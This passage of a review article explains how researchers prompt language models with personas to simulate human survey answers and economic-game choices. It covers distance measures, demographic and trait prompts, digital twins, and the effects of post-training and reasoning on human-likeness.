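# Prompting language models to simulate human behaviour, and what can be inferred from the results

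## What it means to prompt a language model to act like a person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Since about 2022, economists, psychologists, political scientists and market researchers have used these models to simulate people. They give the model a text, called a prompt, that describes a person and a situation. They then compare the model's answers with what real people did, or use them where no human answers exist. The simulated person may be a voter filling in a survey, a shopper rating a new soap, or a player dividing money with a stranger. Simulation is appealing because a study can take minutes and cost a few dollars, but it is difficult to decide what the answers show about real people.

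### How a prompt changes the answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, it computes a probability p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) for every possible next token xₙ. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because the prompt comes first, every later probability depends on it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". A description of a person likewise raises the probability of words that tend to follow such descriptions in the training data.

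A base model has learned only to predict the next token, so its prompt must be a text it can continue. Argyle and colleagues therefore wrote in the first person ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and left the last sentence unfinished. Developers now turn most base models into assistants through post-training, after which a plain instruction in the second person works. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, attribute the large effect of sentences such as "You are self-interested but fair" to this stage, in which developers explicitly train models to follow instructions. Post-training also has a drawback for simulation, because developers typically optimise models to follow instructions and satisfy users rather than to reproduce the full diversity of human behaviour (*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, 2026).

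Most simulations now divide the prompt in two. The system prompt is standing text, placed before the task, that describes who the model is or how it should behave. The task text contains the rules and the question. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the system prompt "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." The task text instructed the model to divide $100 and reply with a whole number only. A persona is a description of a person for the model to answer as. The researchers created one by inserting either "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker" and changed nothing else. The same model without any such word is the baseline model.

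Each answer is a single number, but the model assigns probabilities to many possible numbers. Zhang and colleagues used these probabilities directly. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one and computed the average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, sampled answers instead. They wrote ten neutral versions of the task and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per condition. How much such answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. A hundred answers to one prompt all come from the same distribution, so they do not represent a hundred people. Differences between simulated individuals have to come from differences between prompts.

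The task text must also include any earlier events the model needs to take into account, because the model retains nothing from one run to the next. For games of several rounds, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, combined the rules, the history so far and the question in one prompt, and updated the history after each round. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once. It did cooperate again when the researchers added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

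### Four games

Much of the evidence comes from four games that experimental economists have long played with human participants for real money.

- In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, usually an anonymous stranger. The second player has no say, so a dictator who cares only about money gives nothing.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing.
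- In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to send to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three. The trustee then decides how much to return.
- In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members. When the multiplier is larger than one but smaller than the number of players, the group earns most if everyone gives everything, while each member earns most by giving nothing.

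People depart from pure self-interest in all of these games. Responders in the ultimatum game typically refuse unfair offers, even though refusing costs them money. In the dictator experiments that the economist Christoph Engel pooled in 2011, people gave away about 28% on average. Zhang and colleagues use that figure as their human benchmark, as do Einwiller and colleagues.

### Two ways to measure the gap

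Comparing averages is not enough. If half of a population gives nothing and half gives $50, a model that always gives $25 has the right average but matches no individual's choice. Researchers therefore also compute a distributional distance, which measures how far the spread of simulated answers is from the spread of human answers. Two such distances recur in this literature. In both definitions below, P is the human distribution and Q is the simulated one.

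The Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as piles of sand and asks how much sand has to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. For answers in whole dollars it is

W(P, Q) = Σₓ |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of human answers at or below x dollars and G(x) is the same share for the simulated answers. The result is in dollars. In the example above it is $25, since every unit of sand has to move that far.

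The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly Q predicts answers that come from P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the distribution of people's answers and Q is the model's, is zero when the two are identical and grows as the model gives lower probability to answers that people often choose. Swapping P and Q can change the value. If people split evenly between two options and the model picks one of them 90% of the time, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.51 with natural logarithms, while KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.37.

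Wasserstein distance and KL divergence can disagree sharply. Manning and Horton imagine a $20 dictator game in which eight people offer 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars, while a baseline model offers 3 dollars five times and 4 dollars three times. The Wasserstein distance is about $4.13. The KL divergence is infinite because the simulated sample contains none of the amounts that people chose, and it would still be infinite if the model had offered 5 dollars every time. Analysts who use KL divergence on small samples usually avoid this by giving every option some minimum probability. Wasserstein distance suits amounts of money, where being off by a little is better than being off by a lot. KL divergence also works for options that have no natural order.

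### The first simulations

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method that later simulated surveys followed. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each person's recorded race, gender, age, ideology, party and other details into a first-person backstory. They then measured the probability that GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican or the Democratic candidate. They called the resulting set of answers a silicon sample. The method corrects for the unrepresentative mix of people who write on the internet because it takes the frequency of each backstory from the survey and uses the model only to estimate the probability of a vote given that backstory.

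The average simulated probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the real respondents. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020. The simulated vote matched the real one for 85 to 89% of respondents. Much of that agreement came from people whose backstory nearly revealed their vote. Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans but fell to between 53 and 62% for independents without a party leaning, not far above chance.

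Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, moved from opinions to behaviour. They proposed the "Turing Experiment", in which a model has to reproduce the results of a study across a whole sample of participants. In the older Turing test, a machine only has to pass for one person in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that three suitably prompted models now do so at least half the time, but a model that passes may still misrepresent how people in a population divide money.

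Aher and colleagues varied their simulated participants only by title and surname, but this was enough to change the results. In the ultimatum game, simulated men accepted $2 out of $10 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20% of the time. The team also re-ran Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter orders participants to give another person what they believe are increasingly strong electric shocks. In the simulation, 75 of 100 participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's study. On a test of general knowledge, some of the newer models produced unrealistically accurate results. Most of the participants they simulated gave exactly correct answers to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected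 that post-training caused it.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed using a language model the way economists have long used *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person with fixed preferences whom they place in different situations. They called the model *Homo silicus*. In a recent version of the work, they gave four models dictator games from an earlier study with human participants. Each game had two options, such as 400 for the other player and 600 for oneself, or 700 and 300. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the human participants and from one another, although their training data almost certainly contained the original study. With a persona such as "You only care about your own payoff", they followed the description almost perfectly. Horton and colleagues regard such simulations as closer to economic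 theory than to experiment, and hold that the results still need to be confirmed with human participants.

Later work has not settled how far the early successes extend. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found good agreement for some outcomes and, in other studies, distorted pictures of social groups and deviations across cultures. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of generating silicon samples with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

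### Four claims that a simulation may support

Researchers disagree partly because they draw conclusions of different strength from similar results. A simulation may serve as evidence for how the model responds to a particular prompt, what people do in a setting already studied, what they would do in a new setting, or why they do it. (A setting is the rules, incentives, wording and population of one study.) Each of these claims requires more evidence than the one before.

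Zhang and colleagues' dictator game can illustrate all four. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. On average, the baseline model gave away 46.4% of the $100, compared with 49.1% when the system prompt included the word "generous" and 22.1% when it included "selfish".

Careful measurement is enough to support these numbers as statements about one model under three prompts, but they do not describe language models in general. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models and found that most centred on an equal split, but one, Qwen, more often kept more for itself. The DeepSeek assistant's long system prompt led several models to give more. Google's Gemini was far more generous when the task text called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". A report that "the model gives 46%" therefore needs to include the wording of the prompt.

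The baseline figure does not describe people well, since human dictators give about 28%. The selfish persona comes closer. A researcher could also pool answers from several prompts in fixed proportions, which is called a mixture of prompts. With 78% of the weight on "selfish" and 22% on "generous", the average comes to 28%. This would match only one human average, and only loosely, because Engel's figure pools experiments with different stakes, participants and degrees of anonymity. A firmer claim would need human data from the same setting and a small distributional distance as well as the right average. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that researchers must check each hypothesis and each model against human data, because agreement in the direction of an effect does not establish that a model can stand in for people.

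A mixture that matches human behaviour when the stake is $100 is not guaranteed to predict what people do when the stake is $5, or when every dollar is quadrupled on its way to the recipient. Transfer is the question of whether a prompt chosen in one setting still improves prediction in another. There is reason to doubt it even in this simple game, since people tend to give a smaller share as the sum grows, while Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave a larger one. Manning and Horton describe an extreme case, in which a prompt tells the model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9. This prompt could fit human offers in a $20 game perfectly but would make no sense in a $5 game. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, find that researchers differ widely in how far they are willing to extrapolate. Some extend a validated simulation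 only to small variations, such as a different number of rounds, while others extend it to any experiment that can be described in words.

Even if the mixture passed that test too, it would not show that people give 28% because about four in five of them are selfish and the rest generous. A mixture of 76% "selfish" and 24% baseline also averages 28%, with no generous persona. The "selfish" label is a poor guide to motive, since a truly selfish dictator gives nothing and the "selfish" model gave away more than a fifth of the money. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it are separate achievements. To credit a simulation with an explanation, a researcher would have to state which motive or process it is supposed to capture, then find evidence that distinguishes this account from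 others that fit the same choices. For the dictator game, that could mean new human experiments in which, for example, concern for the recipient and fear of looking greedy lead to different gifts.

Zhang and colleagues altered parts of Llama's internal activity and shifted its gifts in the direction they had predicted. This is causal evidence about why Llama gives what it does, but they caution that it does not establish that the model works through human-like cognitive or neural processes.

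## Describing the simulated person in the prompt

A researcher who wants a model to answer as a particular person must decide how much to say about that person. Some prompts contain no description, while others include the transcript of a two-hour interview. A longer description helps only if the added details are related to the behaviour being studied and the model connects them to that behaviour roughly as they are connected in real people.

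### No persona

The simplest prompt contains only the task, such as "Divide $100 between yourself and another player. Reply with a whole number." It doesn't describe a person, so it adds no assumptions about who is answering. Some researchers add a line they intend to be neutral. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, used three such controls: an empty line, "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are a participant in a psychology experiment".

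The baseline model, however, resembles some groups more than others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness, and compared the ratings with those of human annotators from different groups. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to those of men and women.

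Different models also have different defaults. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) had three models play the ultimatum game with 100 coins. Without a persona, GPT-4o's offers centred on 40 coins, Claude's peaked at 50, and Gemini offered 40 almost every time. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most random variation and so explains part of this uniformity. As responders, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins, whereas people become gradually more likely to accept as the offer rises.

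### Demographic backstories

A demographic prompt might read, "You are a 45-year-old Hispanic woman with a college degree. You live in Texas." Surveys and censuses provide these facts for whole populations, so a researcher can give a simulated sample the same demographic make-up as a real one, as Argyle and colleagues did with voters.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much a description of this kind could help predict a person's responses. Before using any language model, they ran regressions on ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Facts about the raters, mostly demographic but in some datasets also attitudes and habits, explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. A similar but richer set of facts explained about 72% of the variance in the 2012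 US presidential vote.

They then asked six large models to predict individual ratings from four of the datasets, with and without the rater's persona. On the three datasets with graded scales, adding the persona reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points. Most of the gain came from weaker models. GPT-4, the strongest of the six, became slightly less accurate on all three. Personas helped most with texts on which raters often disagreed by a small amount, because a persona could move a prediction by one step but rarely from one end of the scale to the other.

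In their last test, Hu and Collier took 21 questions from the 2012 election survey and paired each with two sets of persona variables. The best model they highlight captured about 81% of the variance that a regression on the same variables explained. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the model's predictions often explained almost none.

The models in this study date from 2023, and newer ones may use a persona better, but they cannot recover information that the description does not contain. The regressions did not include interactions between variables, so the true limit is somewhat higher than these figures. A researcher with a small human sample can easily estimate this limit before simulating thousands of people.

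The phrasing of the same facts matters too. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts in 47 papers and found three common ways to assign the role:

- direct address ("You are a Hispanic woman")
- the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman")
- a short interview in which the interviewee has already stated her gender and race.

Researchers may also convey the demographic facts in different ways, using ordinary words, a name such as "Ms. Garcia", or labelled categories. For example, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) uses labelled categories in a prompt about how "a person of gender 'Female', race 'White', age '25 - 34'" would rate a text.

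Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on five models and up to 15 groups defined by race and gender. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles and answered survey questions. To measure stereotyping, the team counted words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for Asian ones. Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words.

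For the survey answers, the benefit was smaller and came only from the interview format. With OLMo-2-7B, the best-fitting model, the average Wasserstein distance from real opinions was about 0.14 for most formats, compared with 0.25 for random answers. It fell to 0.12 when the interview stated the demographics in words or categories, but stayed at 0.14 when it used a name. Two much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse than random. In 88% of cases, Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer, and almost no human group is that unanimous.

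The model may also associate a name with the wrong group. Some models mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones, and described a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris.

### Caricature and lost variety

A persona produces a caricature when it exaggerates a real difference between groups or invents one. Occhipinti and colleagues measured this by comparing models' ratings of texts with ratings of the same texts by members of the simulated groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators did overall. Telling post-trained models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the overall average by only 0.003, yet the "woman" persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian persona raised the models' politeness ratings.

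Post-trained models matched Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness less well when given a Black persona than when given none. Adding a second attribute did not help, and the worst result in the study was for Black women. In the base versions of the same models, demographic personas improved the match for every group on average. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that post-training causes the problem. But the base models matched people less well to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

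A persona can also improve the fit to human ratings without capturing the group it describes. Without a persona, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did. Most personas raised the ratings, which brought them closer to the human ones, but only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction in which the group differed from the average. Any instruction that made the models give higher politeness ratings would have had a similar effect. To check that a persona captures a group, a researcher needs to test whether the model reproduces the differences between groups, as well as how close its ratings are to each group's.

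A separate problem is that the simulated members of a group resemble one another too closely. Lutz and colleagues found that self-descriptions varied least for nonbinary personas, were also less varied for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas, and were among the most varied for men. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

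Post-training also seems to narrow the answers. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly the models spread their probability over the five points of a rating scale. A score of 0 means all the probability is on one point, and 1 means it is spread equally. Base models averaged 0.92 and post-trained models 0.27. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer cannot represent a group whose members disagree, though a more even spread is not better in itself.

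Which groups a model represents badly depends on the task. In Lutz and colleagues' survey test, the best model came closest to real opinions for Black personas and was furthest off for White ones, roughly the reverse of the pattern in the offensiveness ratings. A model's accuracy for a group on one task is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy for that group on another.

### A named trait or motive

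A prompt can state a tendency directly, such as "You are a selfish decision maker," rather than list facts from which the model must infer it. A researcher can reuse such a prompt unchanged across many tasks, and its intended effect is clear enough to test.

Phelps and Russell ran an early test of this kind on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. They wrote three prompts for each of four roles: altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish. One altruistic prompt described "a selfless philanthropist", and one competitive prompt described "a ruthless equities trader". None of the twelve prompts mentioned a particular game's payoffs, so the same prompts could be used in several games.

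Models can react to details that should not matter, so Phelps and Russell randomised the incidental wording. They varied upper and lower case, the partner's pronoun, the names and order of the options, and whether the model had to explain its choice. For each of the 15 prompts, including the three controls, they drew 30 random combinations of these features and treated each as one participant, for a total of 450. This let them estimate the effect of a role across many wordings, much as an experimenter averages over participants of different ages.

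The participants played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the other player earned nothing. The simulated partner always cooperated, always defected, or started with either move and then copied the participant's previous choice.

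| Role | Share given in the dictator game | Rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

In the dictator game, the models played the selfish and competitive roles almost exactly as described. They gave much more in the cooperative and altruistic roles, but the amounts given in those two roles did not differ by a statistically significant margin.

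The results of the repeated game fit the predictions less well. Phelps and Russell expected selfish participants to cooperate least, whoever their partner was, but competitive ones cooperated less. With the two earlier versions of GPT-3.5, selfish participants also cooperated more with cooperative partners. Phelps and Russell expected altruistic participants to cooperate regardless of their partner. With the November version, they did so at least 75% of the time, but with the earlier versions they cooperated less with partners who defected. Cooperative participants responded to a partner's first move as predicted, but they treated a partner who always defected much like one who defected first and then copied their moves.

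The altruism may have been weak partly because the task text included two instructions that conflict for an altruist. All participants were told to earn as much money as possible and also to stay true to their role. The role prompts also combine a motive with an occupation, so any effect of the "ruthless equities trader" prompt may come from either. More fundamentally, the experiment tested whether the models could act out a role that the researchers had written. As Phelps and Russell point out, real participants are not purely altruistic or purely selfish. Simulating a population would therefore require a mixture of prompts, and researchers usually choose the mixture that fits human data.

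Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, turned the question of whether a model follows a trait prompt into a benchmark. It covers 32 dimensions, including agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the end justifies the means. For each one, the system prompt begins "You abide by the following principles" and continues with one or more statements, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." The model then has to say whether it would make some other statement about the same trait. The answers give a distribution of scores, and the steerability index in the positive direction is

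γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻).

W is the Wasserstein distance, p is the baseline distribution and pₖ is the distribution after k statements in the system prompt. The distribution p⁺ is that of a model that gives every answer in favour of the trait, and p⁻ is that of a model that gives every answer against it. The index for the negative direction swaps p⁺ and p⁻ in the numerator. A value of 0 means the prompt changed nothing, and a negative value means it moved the model the wrong way.

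All six models that Miehling and colleagues tested were easier to steer away from personality traits than towards them. With a single statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct moved an average of 0.20 towards a trait and 0.66 away from it. For IBM's Granite-7B, the figures were 0.07 and 0.19. More statements usually increased the effect, although the stronger models levelled off early and some models occasionally moved back.

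Part of this asymmetry comes from how the index is calculated. It roughly equals the change in the share of answers that favour the trait, so if a model already favours the trait in 80% of its answers, that share can rise by at most 0.2 but can fall by 0.8. Miehling and colleagues attribute the limited steerability both to such skewed baselines and to resistance in particular directions. Researchers should therefore not expect equally strong prompts for and against a trait to produce a symmetrical population.

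Agreeing with a statement doesn't mean acting on it, so the team also looked at some free-form answers. These moved in the expected direction but sometimes went much further than the prompt. When given the single principle "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness", Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that it loved "to stir the pot". Enjoying arguments goes beyond ignoring people, so traits can produce caricatures just as demographic labels can.

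### Numerical trait scores

Words such as "selfish" don't specify a degree. A prompt can instead give scores, such as "On a scale from 0 to 1, your altruism is 0.31, your risk aversion is 0.74 and your patience is 0.52." If the scores come from real people, the traits also vary and occur together in the simulated population as they do in those people.

Kitadai and colleagues took the scores for their simulated players from Econographics, a dataset in which 1,000 people in the United States made choices for real money. It has 21 measures for each person, including altruism, trust, patience and willingness to punish. The researchers gave each of 1,000 simulated players one real person's scores, along with age, gender, country and the result of a short reasoning test. They also tried a shorter version with six of the measures.

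Personas brought all three models closer to human play in the ultimatum game, mostly in the responder's role. GPT-4o's distance from the human responders (in hundredths) fell from 0.289 without a persona to 0.137 with six traits and 0.090 with 21. Its distance from the human proposers fell only from 1.13 to 0.92. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that a responder's decision depends directly on traits such as aversion to inequality, while a proposer must also anticipate what the responder will accept.

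Adding more trait scores to the prompt sometimes made the simulation less accurate. When Gemini played the responder, its behaviour was closest to people's when the prompt gave six traits (a difference of 0.082) and further from it when the prompt gave 21 (0.172). Gemini may have followed the long list too literally and rejected too many offers.

The scores in the prompts came from different people than the human players in the comparison. The study can therefore show that the simulated population as a whole looked more human, but not that a person with a given set of scores would play as the model did. It also had no condition with demographics alone or with invented scores. At a temperature of zero, almost any variation between prompts spreads the answers out, which could by itself make them more like the answers of a varied human population.

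Few datasets contain measured scores, so Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, let the model produce them from an ordinary profile. Their method uses three separate calls:

1. The model reads the profile without seeing the task. It scores five traits, such as sensitivity to fairness, and writes rules such as "betrayal risk reduces cooperation", each with a strength.
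2. It reads these scores and the situation, but not the profile, and describes the person's momentary state, including trust and inner conflict.
3. It decides on the basis of that state and the task alone.

The first result stays the same across tasks, which keeps the simulated person consistent. In tests with four models on two families of classic psychology studies, this procedure matched human results better overall than prompts with no persona, with demographics or with a narrative backstory, even when those prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Deng and colleagues measured group results such as choice rates, not the accuracy of individual predictions. The model guesses the scores from the profile, so they add no information about the person. The gain must come from how the model uses the profile, or from the traits and states that the researchers chose to include.

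### The record of a real person

The most detailed prompts are meant to reproduce one individual. A digital twin is a model that receives a person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts or similar material and predicts what that person would say next. The instruction can be short: "Below are a participant's earlier answers. Answer the next question as this participant would." Most of the prompt is this record of the person. It may reveal habits and opinions that demographic categories miss, but someone has to collect it first.

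For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues recruited over 1,000 US adults through an online panel with demographic quotas. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and answered again two weeks later. People do not always repeat their own answers, and a simulated twin can hardly be expected to predict a person better than that person's earlier answers do, so Park and colleagues divided the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency across the two rounds. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin gets 68% right, the result is 85%.

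Park and colleagues reported that their twins also averaged 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. In 2025, Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 people. According to Hullman and colleagues, these twins reached 88% on a similar measure in behavioural economics experiments.

High scores on this measure can come from common opinions as well as from information about the individual. Suppose that 80% of people answer "yes" to a question and that people repeat their own answer 90% of the time. A program that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time and scores 80/90, or 89%, without using any information about the individual. A twin's prompt may also contain the answer if the interview covered the same subject. Park and colleagues screened the survey questions for such overlap. They have since repeated analyses with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, alongside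 the original GPT-4o.

Toubia's group later tested its twins much more broadly. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares them with their human counterparts in a series of preregistered studies on subjects ranging from luxury goods to obedience and recommendation systems. The group also compared four amounts of description: the full record, a summary of it, demographics only and an empty persona. This comparison shows what the record adds to a model's general knowledge of people, which a ratio of 88% cannot show. The group identified five systematic ways in which twins distort the people they represent, a far more cautious conclusion than the earlier figure suggests.

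Park and colleagues' claim that rich self-reports reduce distortion is compatible with this, because a twin can be less distorted than a cruder persona and still be systematically wrong. Full records are also long and expensive to collect, which is one reason some researchers condense them into behavioural profiles, which are scored lists of tendencies extracted from records such as the participant's past games. With either form, researchers can also run the same study with demographics alone and with no persona, and credit the personal record only with the improvement over both.

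## Choosing the model and its settings

The same description can produce different behaviour depending on the model and how the researcher runs it. The researcher has to make choices about post-training, reasoning, temperature and the form of the answer. Few of these choices have an obviously correct option, and some can change the results at least as much as the persona does.

### Base models and assistants

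Most simulation studies use post-trained models, which are easier to obtain and to prompt than base models. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects models' resemblance to people. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. In one experiment, people pressed a key to say whether "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" was an English word.

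The models had to predict these responses. Their score was the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual response. A probability of one half scores 0.69 and one quarter scores 1.39, so lower is better. A model does well if its probabilities match how often people give each response.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models, and the base model did better in almost every comparison. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference in average scores divided by their standard deviation), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. All three are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. But the gap has grown with each generation of Qwen's instruction-following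 models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

Post-training makes answers more uniform, but this can't fully explain why post-trained models match people less well. If post-training only sharpened the distribution, the model's most likely answer would stay the same and would match people's responses at least as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched them less often, especially in experiments on language and on reasoning, so post-training must also change which answers a model favours. They suggest that base models pick up human errors of reasoning from text, and that developers then train these errors away.

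In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models were more rational than people in economic choices. The models divided 100 points between two accounts at 25 different exchange rates, and the researchers scored how consistent the choices were. A score of 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all of them. When the choices involved risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, whereas the averages in comparable experiments with people range from 0.881 to 0.980.

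Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, makes the theoretical case for base models. Many different people wrote the text from which a base model learns, so Kang describes the model as a "mixture of voices":

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

A base model learns to predict what a person says next from a context that leaves some things about the speaker open. Training it amounts to minimising KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's distribution, so the model has to give some probability to everything people say. Post-training concentrates probability on a few helpful and polite voices. Kang concludes that many reported failures of simulation come from asking an assistant to play a role, not from limits of language models in general.

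In tests on seven model families and five collections of conversations, Kang found that base models predicted people's messages better and preserved more of the messages' variety. To simulate survey respondents, Kang had base models write life stories in reply to open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", matched the stories to the demographics of real respondents, and placed one before each set of questions. The answers matched the distributions in Pew Research Center surveys more closely than answers from earlier persona methods did.

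In the rating tasks of Occhipinti and colleagues, base models matched people less well than post-trained models did. The form of the task may partly explain why this result conflicts with those favouring base models. A Psych-201 transcript includes many earlier responses by the same person, all in the required format, whereas a single rating question includes none. A base model may also go off topic. To address this, Kang has a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model select one without rewriting it.

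Post-training on human behaviour can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model further trained on data from psychology experiments. It predicted responses better even in experiments it had not been trained on, with an effect of 0.28. Adding facts about the participant to the prompt changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02, so personas didn't restore the fit lost in post-training. Where a developer has released both the base model and the assistant, a researcher can compare them on a small set of human data, but for many commercial models only the assistant is available.

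### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This helps with mathematics, but people playing a game may not think for long, and they may not reason as the model does.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested how step-by-step reasoning affects cooperation. The first test was a four-player public goods game in which each player contributes everything or keeps everything. Contributions are doubled and split equally, so players get back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 runs. When it worked through the decision in five or six steps, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the cooperation rate was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first decision reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

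GPT-4o generated these steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The extra steps may therefore have given the model a goal, as well as making it reason for longer.

Li and Shirado next compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running each game 100 times.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
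|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Reasoning was associated with less giving and less cooperation in every model family, but the size of the drop varied enormously. Separately trained models such as GPT-4o and o1 also differ in ways other than reasoning. Claude provides a cleaner comparison because the same model can be run with or without extended thinking, and its cooperation hardly fell. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models.

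The study's title refers to an experiment in which people who decided quickly contributed more than people who took their time. Researchers still dispute what that finding means. Even if it holds, it doesn't show that a reasoning model behaves like a person who is thinking carefully. DeepSeek-R1 gave away an average of 28% in the dictator game, the same as the human average in Engel's review, but its gifts varied far less than people's, with a standard deviation of only four percentage points.

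The choice of model matters more when simulated people interact. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o players became less cooperative as they played with o1, so an unrealistic player can change how the others behave.

### What temperature does

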